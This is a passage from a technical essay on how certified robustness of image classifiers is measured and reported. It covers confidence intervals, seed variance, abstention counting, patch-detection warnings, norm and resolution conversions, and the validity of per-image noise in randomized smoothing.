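The error is larger for a difference between two models. If both have certified accuracy near 50% and were tested on separately drawn images, the 95% interval for the difference is ±6.2 points with 500 images each, ±4.4 with 1,000 and ±1.4 with 10,000. The 14-point gain that Carlini and colleagues reported on ImageNet is well outside all of these intervals. They also reported a deficit of 1.7 points at radius 1.5, but the interval for that difference would be about ±4.3 points even if the baseline had also been tested on 1,000 images, so the published figures do not establish which method is better at that radius.

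### Comparing two models on the same images

A comparison of two models is much more precise when both are tested on the same images. Some images are hard for almost every model, so an unusually hard sample lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference depends only on images that exactly one of the models certifies.

Let b be the number of images that only model B certifies and c the number that only model A certifies. The difference in certified accuracy is (b − c)/N, and its 95% interval is approximately

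$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose that model A certifies 250 of 500 images and model B certifies 265, a gain of 3 points. If the models were tested on separate samples, the interval would be 3 ± 6.2 points, which is too wide to show an improvement. If they were tested on the same 500 images, and B alone certified 20 of them and A alone certified 5, the interval would be 3 ± 1.9 points, and B would very likely be better. If B alone certified 65 and A alone certified 50, the totals would be the same, but the interval would be 3 ± 4.2 points and it would be unclear whether B is better.

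A table of percentages does not distinguish these cases. With totals of 250 and 265, the models could differ on anywhere from 15 to 485 images. Calculating the sharper interval requires the result for each image, but tables give only the totals. Authors also often copy baseline figures from earlier papers, which may have used a different subset or number of images. Releasing a file with the class and radius of every test image would solve the problem with almost no extra work, since CERTIFY already produces both.

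### The training run

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a neural network, such as the starting weights and the order of the training images. Two networks trained the same way with different seeds usually have similar accuracy but may differ in robustness.

In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on each of two datasets, changing only the seed. The datasets were MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and a set of images of the surface of Mars, which the networks had to classify by whether they show frost. To make the networks comparable, they stopped training when test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST and 84% on the Mars images.

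They then ran a neural network verifier on the first 100 test images of each dataset, with a limit of five minutes per image. Here the perturbation size ε is the most that any single pixel may change. Certified robustness is the share of the 100 images for which the verifier proved that the answer cannot change.

| Dataset | ε | Mean certified robustness (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
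|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

Across seeds, the standard deviation of ordinary accuracy was only 0.06 points on MNIST and 0.2 on Mars. But certified robustness on MNIST differed by 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

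Le and Cao compared these figures with 11 papers on improving certified robustness. The largest gain in each paper ranged from 2.0 to 9.9 points, and according to their survey, none reported a confidence interval. Since the largest standard deviation on either dataset exceeds all of these gains, they conclude such results are likely unconvincing.

Their test is lenient in one respect. The difference between two single training runs varies more than either run alone, so a gain has to be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of a single run's results before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If that standard deviation were 6 points, a gain of 10 points from one run of each method would not be enough.

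In another respect it is too harsh, because it uses the perturbation size with the most variation. For Mars, the standard deviation is 11.8 points at ε = 0.0009, about twice its value at any other size. Le and Cao test whether this standard deviation exceeds 8.5 points, the second-largest gain in their survey, and find a p-value of 0.046. This is barely significant even before correcting for picking the largest of six values. At the other five sizes, the standard deviation is between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and five of the 11 papers report larger gains. The MNIST result doesn't have this weakness, since the variation is very large at all three sizes.

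Le and Cao also checked whether a lucky seed stays lucky on other images by splitting the 100 images into two halves. On MNIST the correlation between the halves was at least 97%, so some of these networks really are more robust than others. On Mars it ranged from 31% to 83%, which they take as a sign that luck may not carry over to new images. They may be right, but with only ten networks, the true correlation behind the 31% figure could be anywhere from about −40% to 79%.

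### How far the result reaches

The surveyed papers mostly concern networks that their authors trained or designed to be robust. Le and Cao used ordinary training, which does nothing to control robustness, so there is little reason to expect ten such networks to be equally robust. The verifier's time limit may add to the spread, because an image counts as not certified if the verifier runs out of time, and some networks may be harder to analyze than others. Le and Cao's networks were also small, and they plan to test larger ones and other designs.

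The steepness of the curve matters even more. On MNIST, mean certified robustness falls from 82% to 22% as ε rises from 0.006 to 0.008, or about 30 points for each 0.001. A network that withstands perturbations one seventh larger than average can therefore score about 29 points above average at ε = 0.007. The same calculation for Mars at ε = 0.0009 also gives about one seventh. Because the curve is steep, moderate differences in the perturbation size that networks withstand produce large differences in their percentages.

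In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained their own method on CIFAR-10 with three seeds at each of three noise levels. The standard deviation of certified accuracy across seeds was between 0.05 and 0.44 percentage points at every radius with a nonzero result.

| Radius | Mean certified accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
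|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54.40 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 49.37 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 39.09 | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 28.91 | 0.05 |

Three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. Combining the three noise levels at radius 0.5 gives an estimate of about 0.3 points, and even a cautious upper limit is below one point.

The flatter curve explains much of the contrast with MNIST. Around radius 0.5, certified accuracy falls by only about 2 points for each 0.1 of radius, so a difference of one seventh in the radius would change it by about 1.4 points. The observed variation is smaller, equivalent to a difference of less than 2% in the radius, so these networks also seem more alike in robustness than those of Le and Cao. It is unclear whether this is due to the noise in training, the smoothing itself or the larger network, and three runs of one method on one dataset can't show that other methods are equally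 stable.

Even this small variation can change some rankings. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, two single runs need to differ by about 0.8 points before the seed becomes an unlikely explanation. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison by Sun and colleagues, their method scores 48.3% at radius 0.75 with σ = 0.25, and CAT-RS, an earlier training method, scores 48.2%. Another seed could easily reverse that order. At radius 1.75 with σ = 0.5, the scores are 23.0% and 20.6%, and this gap of 2.4 points is too large for the seed to explain if CAT-RS varies as little as their method.

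## Abstentions and the several meanings of clean accuracy

A smoothed classifier sometimes abstains, returning no class, and papers differ in how they count the images on which this happens. The choice affects both the certified accuracy and the clean accuracy reported with it.

### When the two procedures abstain

CERTIFY abstains when its lower bound on the top-class probability is at most one half. At α = 0.001, the guessed class needs at least 66 of 100 votes to avoid an abstention. The required share falls toward one half as the sample grows, to 55% of 1,000 votes and about 50.5% of 100,000.

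A user who wants only the class, without a radius, can run a cheaper procedure that Cohen and colleagues call PREDICT.

1. Run the base classifier on n noisy copies of the image and count the votes for every class.
2. Keep the two classes with the most votes and ignore the rest.
3. Imagine tossing a fair coin once for each vote these two classes received. Compute the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.
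4. If that probability is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

The chance that PREDICT returns a class other than the smoothed classifier's true favorite is at most α.

PREDICT compares the leading class only with the runner-up, while CERTIFY compares it with all other classes combined. Suppose one class gets 45 of 100 votes, another gets 15, and the remaining 40 are scattered. PREDICT returns the leading class, because a fair coin would split 60 tosses this unevenly only about once in 7,000 tries. CERTIFY abstains because 45% is not a majority, and it would still abstain with a million votes split in the same proportions. If only two classes receive votes, PREDICT is slightly stricter than CERTIFY because its test is two-sided, and it needs 67 of 100 votes to return a class.

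Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet at σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies (n) | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

The appendix text gives the last abstention rate as 4%, but the table beside it and the main text both give 1%. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 reduced abstentions by 11 percentage points, adding 4 points of correct predictions and 7 of wrong ones. Most abstentions therefore fall on images that the smoothed classifier would get wrong. Using the small sample lowers accuracy by four points but takes 0.15 seconds per image instead of 15.

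### Forced abstention

Those rates are for ordinary images. Cohen and colleagues warn that an adversary can make PREDICT abstain much more often, even with a perturbation smaller than the certified radius. The certificate guarantees only that the original class stays the most likely one. An attacker can lower that class's probability to just over one half and raise another's to just under one half, and PREDICT then abstains because it can't determine which is more likely.

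The smoothing formula shows how close to the certified radius an attacker has to get to make PREDICT abstain. If a perturbation is a distance d short of the radius, the original class keeps a probability of at least Φ(d/σ). With 100 noisy copies, PREDICT needs about two thirds of the votes to return a class if only two classes receive votes. In the worst case, it abstains more than half the time when d is below about 0.43σ. This threshold falls to 0.13σ with 1,000 copies, 0.04σ with 10,000 and 0.01σ with 100,000.

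At σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, the margin is about 0.11. An image with a certified radius of 0.5 counts toward certified accuracy at 0.5, but an attack of size 0.4 could make the model abstain more than half the time. That may be tolerable if a person then looks at the image, but if the system has to act at once, the attack has succeeded.

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class leads by some margin. Their tables use the ordinary radius, so the results are for the class that the smoothed classifier favors, which PREDICT would not always return.

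### Which accuracy is the clean one?

A column headed "clean", "standard" or "natural" accuracy may contain any of these:

- the accuracy of the base classifier, or of another ordinary network, run once on each image with no abstentions
- the share of images for which PREDICT returns the correct class, at some sample count
- the certified accuracy at radius 0, which is the share for which CERTIFY returns the correct class with any radius at all

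Cohen and colleagues report that their ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.25 has an accuracy of 65% using PREDICT with 100 copies, 69% using PREDICT with 10,000 copies, and a certified accuracy of 67% at radius 0. They describe the radius-0 figure as the standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier, but it is two points lower than PREDICT's accuracy with 10,000 copies, even though certification used 100,000.

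Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, tested the same kind of network, using weights that Cohen and colleagues had released. With 100,000 copies of each of 500 images, accuracy was 68.8% under PREDICT and 66.8% under CERTIFY at radius 0. For a differently trained network at σ = 0.5, the figures were 57.2% and 55.4%. Both procedures used the same images and sample count, so the gap of nine or ten images must come almost entirely from CERTIFY's majority requirement. Radius-0 accuracy therefore slightly understates how often the smoothed classifier is right. The gap should be smaller on datasets with few classes, where votes are split among fewer options.

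The main subject of that paper is ACES, a system that gives the radius-0 column another meaning. ACES sends each image either to a smoothed classifier or to a more accurate ordinary network that has no guarantee. It chooses by comparing how uncertain the smoothed classifier's network is about the image with a cut-off θ. Every image goes to the ordinary network at θ = 0 and to the smoothed classifier at θ = 1. These are some of the ImageNet results at σ = 0.5, in percent.

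| θ | Natural accuracy | Certified, r = 0 | Certified, r = 0.25 | Certified, r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 83.4 | 83.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 33.6 | 28.2 |
| 0.3 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 48.4 | 39.2 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 | 55.4 | 51.6 | 42.2 |

The first row is an ordinary network with no robustness guarantee, and it has the highest "certified accuracy" at radius 0. Horváth and colleagues count this network's answers as certified with a radius of zero. This is consistent with the formula for certified accuracy, but the number can't be compared with the radius-0 figure of a purely smoothed classifier, which requires a majority vote.

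### Counting abstentions as errors or leaving them out

With 100 copies per image, PREDICT got 65% of the ImageNet images right and 23% wrong, and abstained on 12%. Its accuracy is 65% if abstentions count as errors, and 74% (65 out of 88) if they are dropped from the denominator. Dropping them gives 71% for 1,000 copies and 70% for 10,000. This reverses the ranking, and 100 copies appears to give the best classifier because PREDICT abstains on more of the hard images when it uses fewer copies. Reporting all three shares avoids the problem because readers can then compute either accuracy.

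The standard definition of certified accuracy counts abstentions as errors, because the denominator is the whole test set. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, call this absolute certified accuracy and report a second quantity next to it, conditional certified accuracy. This is the share of correct answers among only those inputs whose certified radius is at least r:

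$$\text{conditional}(r) = \frac{\text{absolute}(r)}{\text{share of inputs with } R \ge r}$$

In the invented five-image test set used earlier, the absolute figures at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 are 60%, 40% and 20%. The conditional figures are 75%, 67% and 100%, and the 100% is based on a single image.

Zhang and Frank apply both measures to regression, where a model predicts a number instead of a class. Their model estimates the rotation angle of a handwritten digit. A prediction is correct if it is within 10° of the true angle, and a certificate guarantees that no perturbation within the radius moves the prediction by more than 10°. They tested three ways of computing the radius on 100 images.

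| Method | Absolute, r = 0.05 | Conditional, r = 0.05 | Absolute, r = 0.15 | Conditional, r = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and gradient | 95% | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| Mean and variance only | 81% | 99% | 2% | 100% |
| α-smoothing, an earlier method | 80% | 100% | 39% | 100% |

At radius 0.15, the conditional figures are identical, although one method certifies 95 images and another only 2. At radius 0.05, the method that certifies the most images has the lowest conditional figure. The two figures for α-smoothing come from different noise levels, because Zhang and Frank chose the best level for each measure separately.

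Conditional accuracy is useful to someone who has received a certified answer and wants to know how far to trust it, since a certified answer can still be wrong. But conditional accuracy is a poor basis for ranking methods unless papers also report the share of inputs that were certified.

Two terms in this paper can also mislead. Zhang and Frank report a 6% "abstain rate" for α-smoothing, meaning that six images received a radius of zero. The model still predicts an angle for those images, whereas a classifier that abstains returns no prediction. They also abbreviate absolute certified accuracy as ACR, which usually stands for average certified radius in the smoothing literature.

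### Warnings in defenses against patches

How a paper treats abstentions matters most for adversarial patches, where an attacker may freely change the pixels in one small region. Some defenses, such as *PatchGuard* (2020), aim to return the correct class despite the patch, which is known as certified recovery. *PatchGuard* notes that this is harder than detecting an attack. *PatchGuard++* (2021) aims only for certified detection, in which the defense may respond to a patched image with a warning. It reports 92.2% provable robust accuracy on ImageNette, a ten-class dataset, against a patch covering 2% of the pixels.

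*PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) also uses detection. It runs a classifier on the full image and on many copies, each with a different region masked, so that at least one mask hides the patch wherever it is. If all the answers agree, the defense returns the class without a warning. An attacker who changes the answer on the full version of a certified image cannot change it on the copy that hides the patch, so the answers disagree and the defense issues a warning.

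One paper on patch attacks reports 69.4% certified accuracy for its own defense and 22.9% for the best recovery method, against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet picture. It says the two figures are not directly comparable. The 69.4% includes images for which an attacker can always force a warning, the patch equivalent of forced abstention, while the 22.9% includes only images that are still classified correctly.

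(Their abstract gives 67.1% for the same setting. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, report that the published version used the same names for different metrics, which may explain the mismatch. They use the corrected 69.4%.)

The clean accuracy of 81.8% beside it is the underlying network's accuracy when warnings are ignored. Huang and colleagues state in a footnote that earlier work on detection defined clean accuracy differently. Under their rule, a correctly classified image is certified exactly when it triggers no warning. So on unattacked images, a user gets a correct answer without a warning 69.4% of the time, and a correct answer with a false alarm another 12.4% of the time.

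Zhou and colleagues explain that some papers on detection methods require a certified image to pass without a warning when unattacked, and others do not. Papers also disagree on whether the defense must detect every patched image with a wrong label or every patched image whose label has changed. These two requirements differ only for images that the network already misclassifies, so the choice between them doesn't affect certified accuracy, which counts only correct predictions.

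Zhou and colleagues allow a certified image to trigger a warning. Their defense, HiCert, can certify an image even when some masked copies get the wrong label, provided the network's confidence in those labels is below a threshold τ. To make this safe, HiCert must also warn whenever a masked copy gets the same label as the full image but with confidence below τ. Raising τ therefore certifies more images but also triggers more warnings. The table gives their ImageNet results for 2% patches, as percentages of all test images. All rows use the same network, whose clean accuracy is 82.5%.

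| Defense | Certified accuracy | Certified, no warning | Certified, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All masked copies must agree | 69.3 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9 | 61.4 | 16.5 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0 | 42.4 | 39.6 |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4 | 13.7 | 68.7 |

HiCert's certified accuracy at τ = 0.8 is almost 13 points higher than the simpler rule's, but 27 points lower if images with a warning do not count. Zhou and colleagues point out that at τ = 1, HiCert certifies every image and warns on every image. Its certified accuracy would then equal the network's clean accuracy, even though the defense would be useless.

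The HiCert paper defends the extra warnings on safety grounds. At τ = 0.8, 97.5% of the unattacked images that pass without a warning are classified correctly, compared with 91.3% under the simpler rule. This helps where a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, as at a security checkpoint with staff to inspect whatever the system flags. But at that setting HiCert also raises a false alarm on 48.6% of the images that the network classifies correctly, up from 16.0%, and its certified accuracy of 82.0% does not reflect these false alarms.

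## What the radius measures: pixel scale, norm, resolution and volume

Two papers can both report certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for perturbations of very different sizes. What the radius represents depends on the units of the pixel values, the norm and the size of the image, and in some recent papers the reported radius isn't the radius of a ball.

### Pixel scale

An image file usually stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most researchers divide these numbers by 255 and state the noise level and the radius on the resulting 0-to-1 scale. Carlini and colleagues use a diffusion model that takes values from −1 to 1 instead. They halve the certified radius before reporting it, because distances are twice as large on this scale. Without that step, an image certified at 0.5 on the usual scale would have counted in the column for 1.0.

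The noise level needs the same conversion, and we can check its scale using the largest reportable radius, which is 3.20σ with 10,000 samples and α = 0.001. If the σ = 1.0 in their ImageNet results were on the wider scale, this limit would be 1.60 after halving, but they certify some images at radius 3.0. Their noise levels must therefore be on the 0-to-1 scale too.

Normalization can cause a larger error. Before an image enters a network, researchers commonly subtract the dataset's mean from each color channel and divide by the channel's standard deviation. Only the division changes distances. For CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues divide the three channels by 0.2023, 0.1994 and 0.2010, which makes every distance about five times as large. On ImageNet the factor is about 4.4. A researcher who added the noise after this step and forgot to convert back would report a CIFAR-10 radius of 0.2 as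 about 1.0.

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by adding the noise first and making normalization the first layer of the base classifier. They depart from this only when they compare smoothing with older methods, whose released networks expected already normalized images. To compare with networks by Wong and colleagues, they divided the CIFAR-10 values by 0.225, so a radius of 1.0 on that plot is 0.225 on the usual scale. Their appendix warns that some CIFAR-10 radii are not comparable with the rest of the paper, but the warning accompanies a different plot, for which they only subtracted 0.5 from each value. Subtracting a constant doesn't change distances, so by their own description the warning belongs with the comparison to Wong and colleagues.

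Many authors write radii as fractions of 255, which keeps the original pixel steps visible on the 0-to-1 scale. A change of 2/255, for example, is two steps. Cohen and colleagues also write their radius of 0.5 as 127/255. The norm determines which changes an attacker can make within such a radius.

### From one norm to another

The ℓ2 norm, used so far for smoothing, combines the changes to all the values, while the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 lets an attacker change every value in an image by two steps at once, but under an ℓ2 limit of 2/255, an attacker who changes one value by two steps can't change any others. Work on neural network verifiers mostly uses fixed ℓ∞ limits such as 2/255 and 8/255.

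For an image with d values, the two norms of a perturbation δ satisfy

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The right-hand side is reached when all d values change by the same amount. An ℓ2 certificate therefore covers every ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε only if its radius is at least ε√d. The next table gives the required ℓ2 radius for three values of ε.

| Dataset | Values per image (d) | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
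|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.110 | 0.220 | 0.878 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.217 | 0.435 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.52 | 3.04 | 12.2 |

In the other direction, an ℓ2 radius of R gives an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a smoothing method called UCAN, lists this rule for Gaussian noise. It reports 70% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 in one table and at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75 in another. Certifying the ℓ∞ radius by this rule requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, so the two figures appear to be the same result expressed in different norms.

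On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report 49% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which converts to an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.33/255. That is a third of one pixel step, a smaller change than an ordinary image file can store. Certifying a useful ℓ∞ radius such as 2/255 this way requires an ℓ2 radius of 3.04, and their best certified accuracy at 3.0 is 12%. Certifying 8/255 with 100,000 samples would require a noise level of at least 3.2, even if every sample voted for the same class.

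The conversion is valid but loose because the ℓ2 ball contains many perturbations that exceed the ℓ∞ limit. On CIFAR-10, a ball of radius 0.435 includes a change of 111 steps in a single value. Suppose a classifier withstands changes of up to two steps in every value of an image but fails when one particular value changes by three steps. It is robust at ℓ∞ 2/255, yet its ℓ2 radius is below 0.012, much smaller than the 0.435 that the conversion requires. Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 is just as loose, since a proof for ℓ∞ 2/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 2/255, or 0.008.

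The ℓ2 ball of radius R is the largest region that can be certified from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. The ℓ∞ region is a cube, and a cube with a half-width above R/√d has corners outside the ℓ2 ball. Certifying a larger ℓ∞ radius would therefore require a different kind of noise or more knowledge of the base classifier.

### Changed pixels and image size

Cohen and colleagues give examples of ImageNet perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 1.0: changing one pixel by 255 steps, ten by 80, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8. The table below adds an example that changes the whole image. It also lists the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes.

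| Values changed | Steps per value | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 81 | 0.32 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 0.032 | 1.0 | 32 |
| 150,528 (all) | 0.66 | 0.0026 | 1.0 | 388 |

"Pixel" here means one color value. A real pixel has three, so turning a black pixel white is a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1.73.

The last row shows that a radius of 0.5, spread over all the values, allows a change of 4.6 steps per value on MNIST, 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. One might therefore expect a fixed radius to be easier to certify on a larger image. Cohen and colleagues consider the objection that smoothing might be less effective at high resolution because its radius formula doesn't contain d. They answer that larger images also tolerate more noise. At σ = 0.5, a hummingbird is easy to recognize in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels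 but hard to recognize in the same picture at 56 × 56.

They make the argument exact by taking a smoothed classifier for small images at noise level σ and building one for images with twice the height and width. The new classifier adds noise at level 2σ, averages each block of 2 × 2 pixels, and passes the result to the base classifier for small images. The average of four independent noise values with standard deviation 2σ has standard deviation σ, so the base classifier receives exactly the same kind of input as before and the vote shares are unchanged. Since the noise level has doubled, the certified radius doubles.

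So doubling the resolution doubles the radius without any improvement in the classifier. A 224 × 224 image is seven times as wide as a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image. By this rule, a radius of 0.5 at the smaller size corresponds to 3.5 at the larger, and 0.5 at the larger size corresponds to 0.07 at the smaller. The argument is a good defense of smoothing, but by the same reasoning, a given radius is a much stricter requirement on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. Researchers nevertheless tend to use the same noise levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0) on both datasets.

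### Certified regions that are not balls

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every value. Hong and colleagues vary it, for example by adding less noise at the center of a picture, where the object usually is, and more at the edges. The noise on value i has standard deviation λσ_i, where λ is an overall noise level and σ_i a multiplier for that value. Dividing each change by its own multiplier turns the noise back into the ordinary kind, so the usual guarantee applies to the rescaled perturbation:

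$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2} \le R, \qquad R = \lambda\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

This region is an ellipsoid, which reaches farther in some directions than in others. Hong and colleagues describe its size with two numbers:

$$\text{worst-direction radius} = \min_i(\sigma_i)\,R, \qquad \text{volume-based figure} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i\right)^{1/d} R$$

The first is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid. The second, which they call ALM ("Alternative Lebesgue Measure"), is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the ellipsoid.

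For example, if an input has two values, with multipliers of 0.25 and 1, and R = 1.5, the certified region is an ellipse that extends 0.375 from the input along the first value and 1.5 along the second. Its worst-direction radius is 0.375. The geometric mean of the multipliers is 0.5, so its volume-based figure is 0.75, which is the radius of a circle with the same area. But an attacker who changes only the first value, by 0.5, leaves the certified region while staying inside that circle.

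Hong and colleagues have a reasonable case for reporting the volume-based figure as well. Staying inside a ball is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, and the worst-direction radius leaves out every safe perturbation outside that ball. If one multiplier is small, the radius is small however far the region extends in other directions. When all the multipliers equal 1, the volume-based figure equals the ordinary radius, so it seems to extend the old measure to new shapes. Hong and colleagues describe it as an auxiliary measure, not a formal guarantee.

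Their tables don't keep that distinction, since they list results by both measures under the same column headings, next to ordinary ℓ2 results from other papers. A baseline's entry at 1.0 covers every perturbation up to size 1.0, but the volume-based entry in the same column does not. Their formula for certified accuracy by volume also requires the prediction to hold for every perturbation with a norm up to the volume-based figure, which the ellipsoid does not guarantee.

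The two rows for UCAN also can't be compared with each other. On CIFAR-10 at 1.0, certified accuracy is 77% by radius and 74% by volume. For any one image, the volume-based figure is at least as large as the radius, so a single model could not score lower by volume. The rows probably come from two models, since Hong and colleagues describe a separate training objective for each measure. When they evaluate the same noise by both measures on CIFAR-10, a fixed pattern with less noise at the center does worse than uniform noise by radius but better by volume.

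The volume-based figure becomes less informative as the number of values grows. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has 3,071 multipliers equal to 1 and one equal to 0.01, with R = 1.5. The volume-based figure is 1.498, nearly the 1.5 it would be if every multiplier were 1, but the worst-direction radius is only 0.015, or about four steps.

Volume also fails to measure robustness to typical perturbations, as opposed to the worst one. Suppose half of the 3,072 multipliers are 0.25 and half are 1, again with R = 1.5. The volume-based figure is 0.75, as in the example with two values. A perturbation in a random direction has its squared length spread almost evenly over all the values, so it leaves the ellipsoid at a size of about $R/\sqrt{8.5}$, or 0.51, where 8.5 is the average of $1/\sigma_i^2$. The certified region has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.75, but in high dimensions two shapes can have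 equal volumes and barely overlap. Here, nearly all perturbations of size 0.75 lie outside the certified region.

The measure comes from *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021), which calls it the proxy radius. *ANCER* counts one certificate as superior to another only if its region contains the other region entirely. For an ellipsoid to be superior to a ball, its worst-direction radius must be at least the radius of the ball. Volume then measures how much larger the ellipsoid is. By this test, the ellipse in the example is not superior to a circle of radius 0.6, because the circle extends farther along the first value. A shared column of proxy radii would still rank the ellipse higher, at 0.75 against 0.6.

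For each image, ANCER searches for the noise multipliers that give the largest volume, on the condition that the worst-direction radius does not fall below the best radius that uniform noise can achieve. Eiras and colleagues solve a relaxed version of this problem, so the condition holds generally, but not always.

They also report the two measures separately. In an ImageNet experiment with the ℓ1 norm, the average radius over the test set was 0.729 with the best uniform noise for each image and 0.730 with ANCER. ANCER's average proxy radius was 1.513. If both measures were reported in the same column, ANCER would seem to have doubled the radius, even though it gained almost nothing in the worst direction.

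### Noise chosen separately for each image

ANCER and the strongest version of UCAN choose new noise settings for every image, so their certificates may not hold. This is a more serious problem than the choice of measure.

The smoothing theorem compares the votes at an image x with the votes at a perturbed copy x + δ, and it assumes that the noise is the same at both, as in ordinary smoothing. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) instead search for the σ that gives each image the largest radius. They explain that the theorem then no longer applies, because the classifier would choose a new σ for the perturbed copy and might give a different answer with it.

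Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) quantified this objection by calculating how much the noise level can differ between two inputs before certification becomes impossible. The figures below are their lower limits on the noise level at a perturbed copy of an image, as a share of the level at the original.

| Dataset | $p_A$ = 0.9 | $p_A$ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.953 |
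| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.994 |

If the ratio is below this limit, no certificate is possible, however close the two inputs are. With a constant σ of 0.5, a CIFAR-10 image with $p_A$ = 0.999 has a certified radius of 1.55. If σ can vary, certifying even a radius of 1 first requires proving that no input within that distance has a noise level more than 4.7% lower than the image's. The levels must be even closer than that, because the limits in the table apply at distance zero.

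The limits are so strict because noise in many dimensions has an almost constant ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, the norm is nearly always within about 1 of 27.7 when σ = 0.5, and within about 1 of 24.9 when σ = 0.45. These ranges don't overlap, so a worst-case base classifier could return "panda" for the larger noise and "gibbon" for the smaller. Lowering σ from 0.5 to 0.45 could then change all the votes without any perturbation of the image.

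Súkeník and colleagues show that a valid certificate is still possible if σ changes slowly enough. They let σ change by a factor of at most $e^{r}$ per unit of distance, with r = 0.01 or 0.02. To certify a radius, they check the most extreme noise levels allowed at each distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this beat a constant σ at 0.12 and 0.25 but was generally worse at 0.5. Numerical problems kept them from using it on ImageNet. They conclude that choosing the noise per input has limited potential to improve on ordinary smoothing, and that the results of several earlier methods, including ANCER, are not trustworthy.

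### Storing past inputs

As a remedy, Alfarra and colleagues propose giving the classifier a memory of every image it has classified, along with the class and certified region. For each new image, the classifier computes a class and a region as usual, then compares them with the stored ones.

- If the new image lies inside the region of a stored image with a different class, it takes the stored class, and its own region shrinks to fit inside the stored one.
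- If the new image lies outside that region but the two regions overlap, the new region shrinks until they no longer do.

Overlapping regions can then never have different classes. Eiras and colleagues say they obtained all their ANCER results with a version of this procedure, in which the classifier abstains whenever two regions overlap. The objection that they had no remedy therefore does not apply to the current version of the paper, though an earlier version may have lacked this step.

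Each new prediction takes longer as the number of images stored in memory grows, and users can no longer get a quick prediction without running the full certification. Eiras and colleagues think the method suits offline uses where speed is not critical. They suggest clearing the memory whenever the model is updated and using a faster search structure for the comparisons.

They also acknowledge that the order of the images can change the results, but found the effect almost negligible in their experiments. Alfarra and colleagues likewise never found overlapping regions with different predictions. This is weak evidence about attacks, because unrelated test photographs are usually much farther apart than the certified radii. Overlaps are likely when someone deliberately submits images that are close together.

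An attacker can also choose the order in which images arrive. If the clean image is already in memory, the guarantee works as intended, because a perturbed copy inside its region receives the stored class. If the perturbed copy comes first, there is nothing to compare it with, so the classifier may store the wrong class for it and may then have to give the clean image that class too. The stored regions remain consistent with one another, but the certified accuracy measured on a test set of clean images does not apply when an attacker submits the first image. Súkeník and colleagues also consider the remedy inadequate, and say it inherits the practical and philosophical problems of an earlier method that divides the input space into regions.

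### What a deployed classifier receives

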